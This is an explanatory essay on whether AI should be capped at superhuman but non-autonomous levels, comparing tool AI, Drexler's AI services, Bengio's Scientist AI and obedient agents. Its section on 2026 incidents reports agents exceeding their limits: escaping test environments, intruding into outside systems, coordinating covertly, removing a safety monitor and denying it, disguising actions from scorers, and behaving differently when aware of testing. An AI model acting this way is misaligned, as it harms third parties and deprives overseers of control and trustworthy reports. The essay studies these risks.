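# Should AI be capped at a superhuman but non-autonomous level?

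## What is meant by a servile but superhuman AI?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety propose capping AI's autonomy but not its skill, so that people can benefit from increasingly capable machines without losing control of them. Under such a cap, a system could outperform the best human experts in science, engineering or forecasting, but it would have no goals of its own, take no unsupervised action and never modify itself. It would be servile in the sense that it would answer people's questions and leave them to decide what to do next.

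Most of the discussion concerns a few designs. Tool AI works out answers or plans, displays them, and leaves any action to people. Comprehensive AI services, proposed by Eric Drexler, would provide general intelligence through a growing set of task-specific services. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would learn to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it.

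The main alternative to all of these is the obedient agent. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. An obedient agent is one trained to follow human instructions. Supporters of both approaches want an AI that serves people, but they disagree about whether to train it to pursue the right goals or build it to pursue no goals at all.

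### Ability and agency

Ability is how well a system performs intellectual tasks. Agency is the degree to which it pursues goals through its own actions. Existing machines show that one system can have more ability than another but less agency. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the structures of proteins, a hard scientific problem. Yet in *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) observe that people do not usually consider it an agent, because it only makes predictions. A robot vacuum cleaner has far less ability, but Chai and Railton grant it a little agency because it maps the room, checks the floor for dust, and turns itself on and off accordingly.

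AlphaFold is a narrow program. The argument that a broadly capable system could be just as passive rests on the difference between predicting and choosing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause from being an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events. A criminologist can work out how a burglar would break into a house without breaking in herself. More knowledge improves the forecasts, but on this view it doesn't give the system a motive to act.

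*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research program, contains the most detailed definition of agency in this debate. It describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree.

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change the world. Their example of a mind with none is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act. Internet access gives an AI a great many affordances. Even a system inside a sealed test environment keeps some, because it can influence the people who operate it.
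- **Goal-directedness** is the holding of preferences about how the world turns out. A goal-directed system favors one outcome over another when all else is equal.
- **Intelligence** covers acquiring knowledge, remembering it efficiently and reasoning with it.

Goal-directedness is the least obvious of these. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities to labels is not, but it acquires a preference if its developers give one label twice the weight of another. A language model trained only on human text also has no goals in this sense, because it only models how that text is distributed. Companies then typically add goals through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results its outputs produce. Even the untuned model can serve a goal if someone writes the goal into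 its prompt and builds a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its outputs.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they fear, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would lack goal-directedness. Its designers also limit its affordances to computing probabilities, in case some goal-directedness emerges anyway.

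This definition is awkward for describing a cap because it treats intelligence as part of agency. A more intelligent system is then to that extent more agentic, so the scales for ability and agency are not independent. The simplest fix is to count intelligence as ability, which leaves affordances and goal-directedness on the agency scale. This fits the proposal well enough, since a cap limits those two but not ability.

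Chai and Railton would object to the separation for other reasons. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They argue that acting is a primary way of learning, so agency is part of how animals and machines become intelligent. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, got better as its developers removed human input. If that pattern holds generally, a cap on agency would also limit ability. But a finished system might not have to be an agent, since all the acting could take place during training.

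The table places five kinds of system on the repaired scales. The placings are rough judgments.

| System | Ability | Agency | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Superhuman at one task | Very low | It ranks routes and displays the best; a person drives |
| Chatbot | Broad and often expert | Low to middling | Tuning gives it preferences about its answers, but it acts only through text |
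| Theorem prover | Very high, in mathematics only | Low | It searches hard for a proof and touches nothing outside the problem |
| Coding agent | High across much of software engineering | High | It edits files, runs programs and picks its own next step |
| Scientist AI, as designed | Broad and superhuman, if the design works | Very low | It assigns probabilities to statements; any action comes from code around it |

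According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI". His original example was Google Maps, which uses complex algorithms to plot a route and then shows it to the user instead of driving the car.

The theorem prover is harder to place in the table. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency by behavior alone, as consistently steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. By that standard, a program that reliably finds proofs has a lot of agency, as does a chess program. The prover ranks low in the table because it steers outcomes only within a formal problem, but someone who cares mainly about goal-directedness could reasonably rank it higher.

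### Three restrictions in one

The cap prohibits an AI from having its own goals, acting without supervision or modifying itself. A system can respect one of these bans and break another.

An untuned language model has no preference about money, but if a scaffold trades shares on its outputs, trades can go through all day without anyone reviewing them. Bengio and colleagues raise the same possibility for Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some aim, execute the answers automatically, and feed the results back in. In their 2026 paper, they accept that their guarantees cover only the Predictor, the component that assigns probabilities, and do not stop anyone from making it part of an agent. A cap that examined only the model would miss the autonomy added by the rest of the system, so it has to apply to the whole system.

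The reverse case is a chess program that displays its moves for a human player to make or ignore. It has a goal but cannot act on it. This is harmless in chess, but it might not be in a system that advises on corporate strategy or weapons. If such a system favored some outcome, it could slant its advice, and the person approving each step would be approving steps chosen to look good. Requiring human approval therefore does not give the same protection as building a system without goals.

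A system can modify itself while obeying both other bans. For example, a forecasting model might retrain itself every night on how the world responded to its published forecasts. It starts with no goals and only produces numbers for people to read, but over time the retraining could favor forecasts that help make themselves come true. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for the Predictor by requiring that it learn from a fixed body of data and that its deployed answers never influence later training. By contrast, a coding agent whose developers have frozen its parameters never modifies itself, but it may work all night without review.

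The phrase "goals of its own" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, a capped system has no preferences about outcomes at all, even ones that people gave it, so even the chess program would not qualify. On a lenient reading, it has no goals beyond those that people give it. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of the goals of today's AI agents, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. An ideally obedient agent would therefore meet the lenient condition and violate the cap only by acting unsupervised. Bengio's proposal depends on the strict reading, because much of its safety argument is that the system has no preferences that training could get wrong.

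### Obedience and the absence of goals

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is a current example of service through obedience. OpenAI reorganized it on October 29, 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

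A servile but superhuman AI would do more than follow instructions literally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that because the company's models are taking more consequential actions, they need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new text says a model may warn users that they are making a mistake but should not substitute its own judgment for theirs. A new section also requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

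OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) explained how obedience relates to the three restrictions. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 edition similar in philosophy and practice to the one it replaced.

In its October 2025 text, OpenAI barred models from pursuing any goal that their instructions did not entail, including self-preservation, evading shutdown, and accumulating computing power or credentials. Models were not to take actions directly aimed at benefiting humanity unless someone instructed them to. OpenAI did allow unsupervised action within an agreed scope, with a time limit after which the model must stop. It argued that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that asking too often could train users to approve everything automatically. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, the model proposes flights, a hotel and a budget of $4,000, and once the user agrees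 it makes all the bookings. Under a cap, a person would approve or make each booking. OpenAI also prohibited self-modification unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorized it, which falls short of a full ban.

Scientist AI and an obedient agent might behave identically when someone tries to shut them down, but for different reasons. The obedient agent may be able to resist but has learned not to. Scientist AI's Predictor, if the design works, has no preference about whether it keeps running.

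That difference matters most when training falls short. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, recalls that a week earlier the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A single case does not show how common such behavior is, but it illustrates the type of failure, in which a system that can act does something its developers told it not to do. A Predictor would more typically fail because it gave a wrong answer, for lack of data or computing power, or because a person misused a correct one. Bengio and colleagues leave both failures outside their safety argument, and neither is trivial. For example, a mistaken estimate of a new pathogen's danger could lead to deaths even if the system had no goal.

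### Temporary or permanent, forecast or proposal

Supporters of a cap may want it to be permanent, or to last only until researchers learn to control superhuman agents. Bengio and colleagues leave both options open in their 2025 paper, where they argue that humanity must either choose not to build superintelligent agents or make them safe by design first. One use they foresee for Scientist AI is helping researchers build even smarter systems more safely, which fits a temporary cap better. A temporary cap needs an agreed test for when to lift it, and people under commercial pressure will be tempted to declare the test passed. A permanent cap avoids that problem, but any benefits it forgoes are lost indefinitely.

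The prediction that advanced AI will be non-agentic is also distinct from the recommendation that it should be. Karnofsky made a recommendation. He agreed that generally intelligent agents would be dangerous and argued that developers did not need to build them. Drexler's account of AI services is in large part a forecast of how the technology would develop. What companies build is direct evidence for or against a forecast. It may make a recommendation harder to carry out without showing that the recommendation is wrong.

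The non-agentic picture has been a poor forecast, because the leading systems of late 2026 are agents. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites Anthropic's Claude Code, which autonomously performs software engineering that skilled engineers would typically do, and notes that OpenAI's charter defines its target as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 percent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building agents.

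A cap would thus reverse the direction of both research plans and products already in use. In case this does not happen, Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI so that it could also work as a guardrail on other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

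## Why stop short of autonomous AI?

The case for a cap is an argument about risk. Its supporters accept that autonomous agents may be more useful than systems that only answer questions, but they doubt that the extra usefulness is worth the chance of losing control of something more capable than people. The argument has four premises:

1. Training a system on the outcomes of its actions can give it goals that its developers did not intend.
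2. Almost any goal makes certain instrumental goals useful, such as staying switched on or gaining resources.
3. The more capable a system is, the harder it is for people to detect and correct such goals.
4. Loss of control may be permanent, while people can lift a cap.

If these premises hold, developers have a strong reason to withhold autonomy until they know how to give a system the goals they intend. The argument doesn't require an AI to be conscious or to wish anyone harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which predates today's agents, described a similar path from flawed rewards to misaligned goals to power-seeking.

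### How training could produce unintended goals

Developers train the most advanced models in two stages, and Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 11, 2026) that both can introduce goals that nobody chose. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text that people wrote while pursuing their own goals, so the patterns it learns include those goals. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and winning the approval of human raters or of AI systems that predict the raters' scores.

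Approval is an imperfect measure of what developers want, because raters can miss things and be swayed by flattery. Bengio's most familiar example is sycophancy, where an answer that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than a true one.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways a goal can go wrong. In goal misspecification, developers reward something slightly different from what they want, much as a badly worded law leaves loopholes. In goal misgeneralization, they reward the right thing, but the model learns a different goal that produces the same behavior during training. The difference appears only after release, when circumstances change.

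A user's instructions can have loopholes too. Newsday described how Andrew Bird, an Australian technologist, asked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent canceled the reservation of the person at the top, which moved Bird from fourth to third. A capped system could have proposed the cancellation, but Bird would have had to carry it out himself.

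AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a project that forecasts AI development, raises the objection that a model might learn the goals its developers intend, since those would score well in training. But it also notes that many proxies for those goals would score well. The premise therefore establishes that unintended goals are possible, but not how common they will be.

The premise about instrumental goals is based on what a rational goal-seeker would do. An agent cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, and more resources usually help. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent weaker than its overseers would have reason to hide its aims from them until it could resist. This reasoning is strongest for broad, open-ended goals. An agent whose only aim is to book a flight by noon gains little from running past noon. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons and narrow expertise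 among the ways to make agents safer, and a developer of obedient agents could adopt both without accepting a cap.

### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, the evidence for these premises came mostly from theory and staged experiments. In May 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done.

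A much larger incident followed in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) initially reported that the aim was to steal the answers to the test. In August, OpenAI and two outside research groups published technical reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026).

The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, found a different motive. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the automated scorer so that they could hide that method from it. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Some sacrificed their own tasks to help the group. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators studied, an agent had disguised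 what it was doing.

This is the best public evidence for the premise about instrumental goals. Nobody had told the agents to communicate, break into a company or falsify records, but each action helped them toward a high score. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published by BNN Bloomberg as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio called this kind of autonomous action the central threat.

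Anthropic's assessment of September 9, 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In July, Anthropic had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models themselves were at fault. They showed bias by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

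In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that outside organizations then installed. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points partway through the episode and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company and assumed this was allowed. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.

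Unlike the Hugging Face agents, these models worked alone. Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the exercises. The four incidents are therefore good evidence that training can leave a model willing to do harm to complete a task, but not evidence of a drive to survive or gain power.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI (2026) describes how the model tried to slip harmful code into a real software project and pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

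Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to describing these events as "rogue" behavior, calling the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Bengio partly anticipates this complaint. He writes that a model "seeks" things only in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and that companies remain accountable for how they train their systems. The four premises don't depend on the word "rogue", because they concern what a system does.

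A more practical objection is that these were failures of containment. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned, and the models were running without the cyber safeguards included in its released products. A defender of the obedient agent can conclude that the remedy is tighter isolation, better monitoring and more training. But most customers want agents to act on real systems, and nobody can isolate an agent from the systems it is supposed to work on.

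A cap that required a person to approve every consequential step would have given someone a chance to stop the intrusion before it reached outsiders. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turn. Even so, a reviewer can miss a problem. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the Mythos 5 episode, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A tired human reviewer might make the same mistake, which is one reason Bengio wants to remove the AI's goals as well as supervise its actions.

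### Does ability make correction harder?

Bengio argues that a larger model, trained for longer, should in theory be better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including actions that exploit gaps in its instructions. A small ambiguity that causes no trouble in a weak system can therefore become a serious flaw in a strong one. His 2025 paper with colleagues links this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes hard for it.

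The recent evidence is less clear. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model would take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30 percent. Anthropic suspects that better training explains the improvement. If so, training can make models more obedient without making them less capable, as the obedient agent requires.

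However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, and testing becomes less informative as models get better at recognizing tests. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

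In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considers the danger from AI that conducts AI research, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The premise that more capable AI is harder to correct is therefore mainly a forecast about stronger systems, and it is the least secure of the four premises.

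### Reversibility and the price of a cap

Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements between rivals usually last only while neither can be sure of winning a conflict. If superintelligent agents could win easily, people would have nothing to bargain with and might never regain control. They compare such agents to invasive species, which can displace native ones without hostility. A cap that turns out to be unnecessary would slow progress for some years, but people could then remove it.

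They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. The principle doesn't specify how much to give up for the sake of caution, so policymakers need at least a rough calculation to decide that.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people care about the next 100 years, and measure value in years of life with fully autonomous AI that stays under control. If AI provides 40 percent of the full value during a ten-year cap, each capped year loses 0.6 of a year's worth, for a total loss of six years' worth. If losing control would destroy all 100 years' worth, each percentage point of risk removes one year's worth on average. The cap is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of permanent loss by more than about six percentage points, for example from 16 percent to below 10.

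In general, the required cut in risk is the length of the cap, multiplied by the share of value lost while it lasts, divided by the horizon. Here that is 10 × 0.6 ÷ 100, or 6 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of the cap | Value at stake | Required cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years' worth | 100 | 6 points |
| The cap lasts 20 years | 12 | 100 | 12 points |
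| Capped AI provides 70 percent of full value | 3 | 100 | 3 points |
| The horizon is 50 years | 6 | 50 | 12 points |
| The horizon is 1,000 years | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6 points |
| Losing control destroys only half the value | 6 | 50 | 12 points |
| Each year counts 3 percent less than the one before | About 5 | About 32 | 16 points |
| The cap is permanent | 60 | 100 | 60 points |

Someone who cares about the distant future should consider a ten-year cap a very small sacrifice, but someone who discounts the future at 3 percent a year, as an economist might, would need a much bigger reduction in risk to justify it.

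The relevant risk is the risk from an obedient agent, because that is what companies would build without a cap. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 percent. If the risk were exactly 10 percent, the ten-year cap would have to reduce it by six points, which is more than half. If training for obedience had already reduced the risk to 4 percent, no cap could reduce it by another six points.

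The calculation also assumes that researchers would learn more about controlling agents during the ten years. If they learned nothing, lifting the cap would expose people to the same risk as before. And it assumes that autonomous systems would deliver their full value as soon as the cap ended, although companies would need time to build and adopt them.

People can in principle lift a temporary cap, but how valuable that option is depends on whether they actually would. Officials could leave the cap in place out of habit, or because certain professions had come to depend on it. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the cap becomes permanent, the expected loss from it rises from 6 years' worth to 11.4, and the required cut in risk nearly doubles.

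### Misuse and concentration of power

A system without goals will answer a criminal's question as readily as a doctor's, unless something stops it. Bengio and colleagues leave misuse out of their safety argument and call for separate technical, security and legal measures against it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud, influence campaigns and biological misuse. In some of these areas, good advice alone could cause much of the harm.

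A cap would still make certain crimes harder. Smith (2025) reported on what Anthropic called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. The people directing such an attack would need more staff and time if the AI could only advise them.

Delegating to AI may also make people less reluctant to cheat. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had participants instruct machines to perform tasks that offered an incentive to cheat. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set a high-level goal or supply training examples instead of saying exactly what to do. Under a cap, people could still make vague requests, but a person would have to carry out or approve any dishonest step. This might restore some of the reluctance, though the experiment did not test a cap.

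Concentration of power is a harder problem for supporters of the cap, because a cap does not spread access to superhuman AI. A government or company with exclusive access to superhuman advice on strategy, weapons or persuasion could gain an enormous advantage, even if people carried out every plan.

But obedient agents could make this worse. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders, leak them or carry them out slowly. A ruler with enough obedient agents could do without these people, and the more obedient the agents, the weaker this check would be. A cap preserves this check for as long as plans need people to carry them out. That is an advantage over obedient agents, but it doesn't replace laws about who may use powerful AI and for what.

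### Lives lost to delay

Delay can also do permanent harm. If a cap delays the cure for a disease by ten years, lifting the cap later doesn't help the people who died of the disease in the meantime. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If a ten-year cap prevented AI from averting 5 percent of those deaths, a figure again chosen purely for illustration, there would be 30 million more deaths over the decade.

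Whether a cap would save lives overall depends on how many deaths autonomous AI could have prevented. If losing control would kill everyone alive today, a cap that resulted in 30 million deaths would have to cut that risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points to save lives overall. If autonomous AI would have prevented every death in that decade, the cap would result in about 600 million deaths and would have to cut the risk by more than seven points. Neither figure counts future generations, whose interests favor caution if the danger is extinction.

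Supporters of the cap reply that it would delay only the benefits that autonomous AI could add to those of capped AI. Scientists could still use superhuman systems to generate hypotheses and design experiments, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to speed up research dramatically. The cap would therefore slow progress most where it depends on machines acting without people. How much medical progress or economic growth depends on this is uncertain.

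A permanent cap is much harder to defend. In the illustration, it must cut risk by 60 percentage points to be justified, and assuming a longer future does not help, because the value it gives up grows too. A permanent cap makes sense if capped AI could provide nearly all the value of autonomous AI, or if nobody could ever make agents safe. Anyone who accepts neither claim but still takes the risk seriously has reason to prefer a temporary cap.

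### Is it wrong to build willing servants?

The arguments so far concern only human interests. If some future AIs matter morally for their own sake, it may be wrong to create them as servants, even happy ones. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that this would be wrong, other things being equal. His concern is autonomy in the sense of self-government, not how long a system runs without human review.

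Bales considers a favorable case in which AI servants are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. He still thinks their self-government is impaired, for two reasons. First, a servant that cooks only because a human wants to eat has no independent desires. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife wholly devoted to serving her husband. Second, the servant's makers chose its desires to suit themselves, and so created it as a tool.

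The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended the opposite view, that it is morally acceptable to design robots that want to serve. Petersen argues that a servant that gets what it wants, and enjoys it, has no grounds for complaint. He also gives little weight to the feeling that robot servitude is wrong, because such gut reactions have a poor record in ethics. Bales answers that considered moral judgments are more than gut reactions and that instinctive sympathy has helped drive many moral reforms.

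Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are closer to Bales. They worry especially about AIs of human-level sophistication that are designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Their "No-Relevant-Difference Argument" holds that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them justifies it, and that being artificial is not enough by itself.

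An obedient agent with moral status would closely fit Bales's description of a willing servant. Its situation might be worse, because his imagined servants want to serve from the moment they exist, whereas developers usually train obedience into a model that has already learned from human writing. Bales notes that changing an AI's existing desires through training might amount to brainwashing, but he sets that problem aside.

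A system without goals seems to avoid the objection, because Bales defines a willing servant as one that desires to serve, and a system with no desires cannot desire that. This defense works only if the cap is read strictly, to mean that a system has no preferences at all. A system that adopts whatever goals people give it would closely resemble Bales's servant.

Even on the strict reading, a system might matter morally without wanting anything, because on some views consciousness is enough for moral status. If it could suffer, it would have an interest in the suffering stopping, even if it never acted on that interest. Its makers would also have designed it so that it could never object. Bales denies that a servant becomes more independent by having fewer desires of its own, and someone who agrees might see a mind built without any desires as the most complete servant. But this objection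 applies only if the system has a mind with something to lose, so it would not apply to a Predictor that is no more conscious than a weather model.

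## Can tools and separate services do what an agent would?

People would lose little under a cap if passive systems could give them most of what an agent would. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 and 2012 that one powerful program could do this by displaying its plans instead of carrying them out. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of specialized programs could do it together. Both proposals drew detailed criticism, and AI has since changed enough to settle some of the disagreements.

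### Display or execute

Karnofsky sketched his idea in an exchange with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, then developed it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build an autonomous "Friendly AI" with carefully chosen goals. In his account, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a program first calculates which action would best meet some criterion, given a fixed set of data. The programmer chooses whether the program then acts as a tool, which displays the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, or as an agent, which carries the action out.

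The code that Karnofsky wrote out for Tallinn turns the user's request into a scoring function U. For each possible action a, it predicts the outcome f(a, D) from the data D, and it keeps the action whose outcome scores highest:

best action = the a that maximizes U(f(a, D))

The last line of a tool's program reports an action. Replacing that line with an instruction to execute the action would turn the program into an agent.

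Karnofsky's main example of such a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can change the settings and try again. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate manipulation from a program with no aim beyond the calculation.

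Karnofsky also replied to objections that a tool would need to act on its own to collect data or improve itself. He argued that it can recommend how to collect more data and leave the decision to people, and that its designers can improve it with a process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool. Some objected that a power-hungry developer would build an agent anyway. He answered that such a developer would probably ignore research on safe goals too, so the right response was security against reckless developers.

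In his answer about data, he conceded that he expected people to stop reviewing some kinds of data collection once experience had shown that these kinds worked as intended. Each review that people drop gives the system a little more autonomy, so a tool could become an agent gradually without anyone deciding that it should.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought a tool would be harder to make safe than it sounded, though he did not rule out that it might be the best design. Tools and agents both need a way to work out what the user wants, a model of the world and a method of planning. A tool also needs a way to explain its plans. Mistakes in any of these can make its advice dangerous.

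He also pointed out that Karnofsky's code examines every possible action, which no planner can do in practice. It took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves to solve, and about 15 more to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. A general planner faces far larger problems, so it has to search selectively. Its recommendations then depend on its shortcuts as well as the scoring function, and its designers may understand the shortcuts poorly.

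Karnofsky thought that AI would naturally develop as tools because most software already worked that way. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the software that leaves decisions to them and forget the rest. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders, all without anyone's approval. Yudkowsky's description of ordinary software is more accurate than Karnofsky's, but it doesn't show that people should give a superhuman planner the same freedom.

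### Plans that nobody can check

The most serious problem raised in Yudkowsky's reply is that the human reviewer may be unable to check the tool's recommendation. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason was a search through billions of possible continuations. A more powerful tool might propose a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If nobody can confirm from the sequence how the protein will fold, the person approving the plan is mostly trusting the machine.

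How much this matters depends on whether people can test the answer without following the reasoning. Anyone can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube by making the moves, although checking that no shorter solution exists is much harder. A laboratory can make the protein and see what it does. But a government cannot test a nuclear strategy or a 30-year economic plan before adopting it. The tool is therefore most useful, relative to an agent, when people can easily test its answers before relying on them.

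Even if the program must produce plans that its users understand, it can fail in unexpected ways. Yudkowsky adapted a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the despairing patient commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, the patient understood it, and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the program only on the final outcome has the opposite weakness, because a false explanation may sometimes lead the user to a higher-scoring result.

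*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offered a partial solution by distinguishing between optimizing advice for its actual results and optimizing a plan for the results it would have if someone followed it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that plan A would be worth 100 but only 30 percent of people would accept an honest description of it, while plan B would be worth 60 and a slick presentation would persuade 90 percent. A program that optimizes for actual results will present plan B, because its expected value is 54 (0.9 × 60), compared with 30 (0.3 × 100) for plan A. A program that assumes people will follow the plan compares 100 with 60 and presents plan A.

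This removes the reward for persuasion, but it doesn't make plan A easier to check. Drexler also acknowledged that competition might still favor systems whose messages appealed to people for the wrong reasons.

Philosopher Nick Bostrom compared four types of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The table draws on *Superintelligence 15*, part of researcher Katja Grace's reading guide to the book.

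| Type | What it does | When people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | Before acting on each answer |
| Genie | Carries out a broad command, then waits for another | When they give each command |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly toward long-range aims | Mainly when they set it up |
| Tool | Calculates and displays, with no design for pursuing goals | Before acting on each result |

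An oracle and a tool may look the same to a user, but an oracle can be an agent that its makers have confined to answering questions, while Karnofsky's tool has no motives to confine. An obedient agent resembles a genie when its tasks are short and a sovereign when they are long, and Bostrom thought there was little difference between the two.

Bostrom argued that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle could explain how to build a genie, and a sovereign could limit itself to answering questions. The types therefore differ more in how people might control them than in what they could achieve. He also didn't think it was obvious how they rank in safety, since even an oracle that works perfectly may give enormous power to whoever asks the questions. And he doubted that leaving goals out of the design would be enough to make a system safe, because a sufficiently powerful search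 for solutions can behave much as if it were pursuing a goal.

A genie or sovereign could describe what it was about to do and wait for consent, which would give people some of the protection that a tool offers. But Grace notes that any description of a complicated future has to be a short summary. If the system misunderstands what people value, it may leave out the details they would object to. A preview, like a tool's report, helps most when the system can tell that a feature might matter but isn't sure how people feel about it.

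Instrumental goals may also reappear in a tool's plans. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong observes that most plans would go better if the AI that produced them also supervised them. A tool that ranks plans by their expected success will therefore rank highly the ones that bring people back to it for more advice. Even if it has no preference about its own future, anyone who follows its plans will come to depend on it. Its designers could have it assume that it will be unavailable later, but its plans would then be worse.

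### How comprehensive AI services would work

In his earlier work on nanotechnology, Drexler came to favor factories that build things with atomic precision over tiny machines that copy themselves. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, notes the parallel with his view of AI. In both cases, Drexler wanted the benefits of a self-improving technology without any single machine that reproduces or improves itself.

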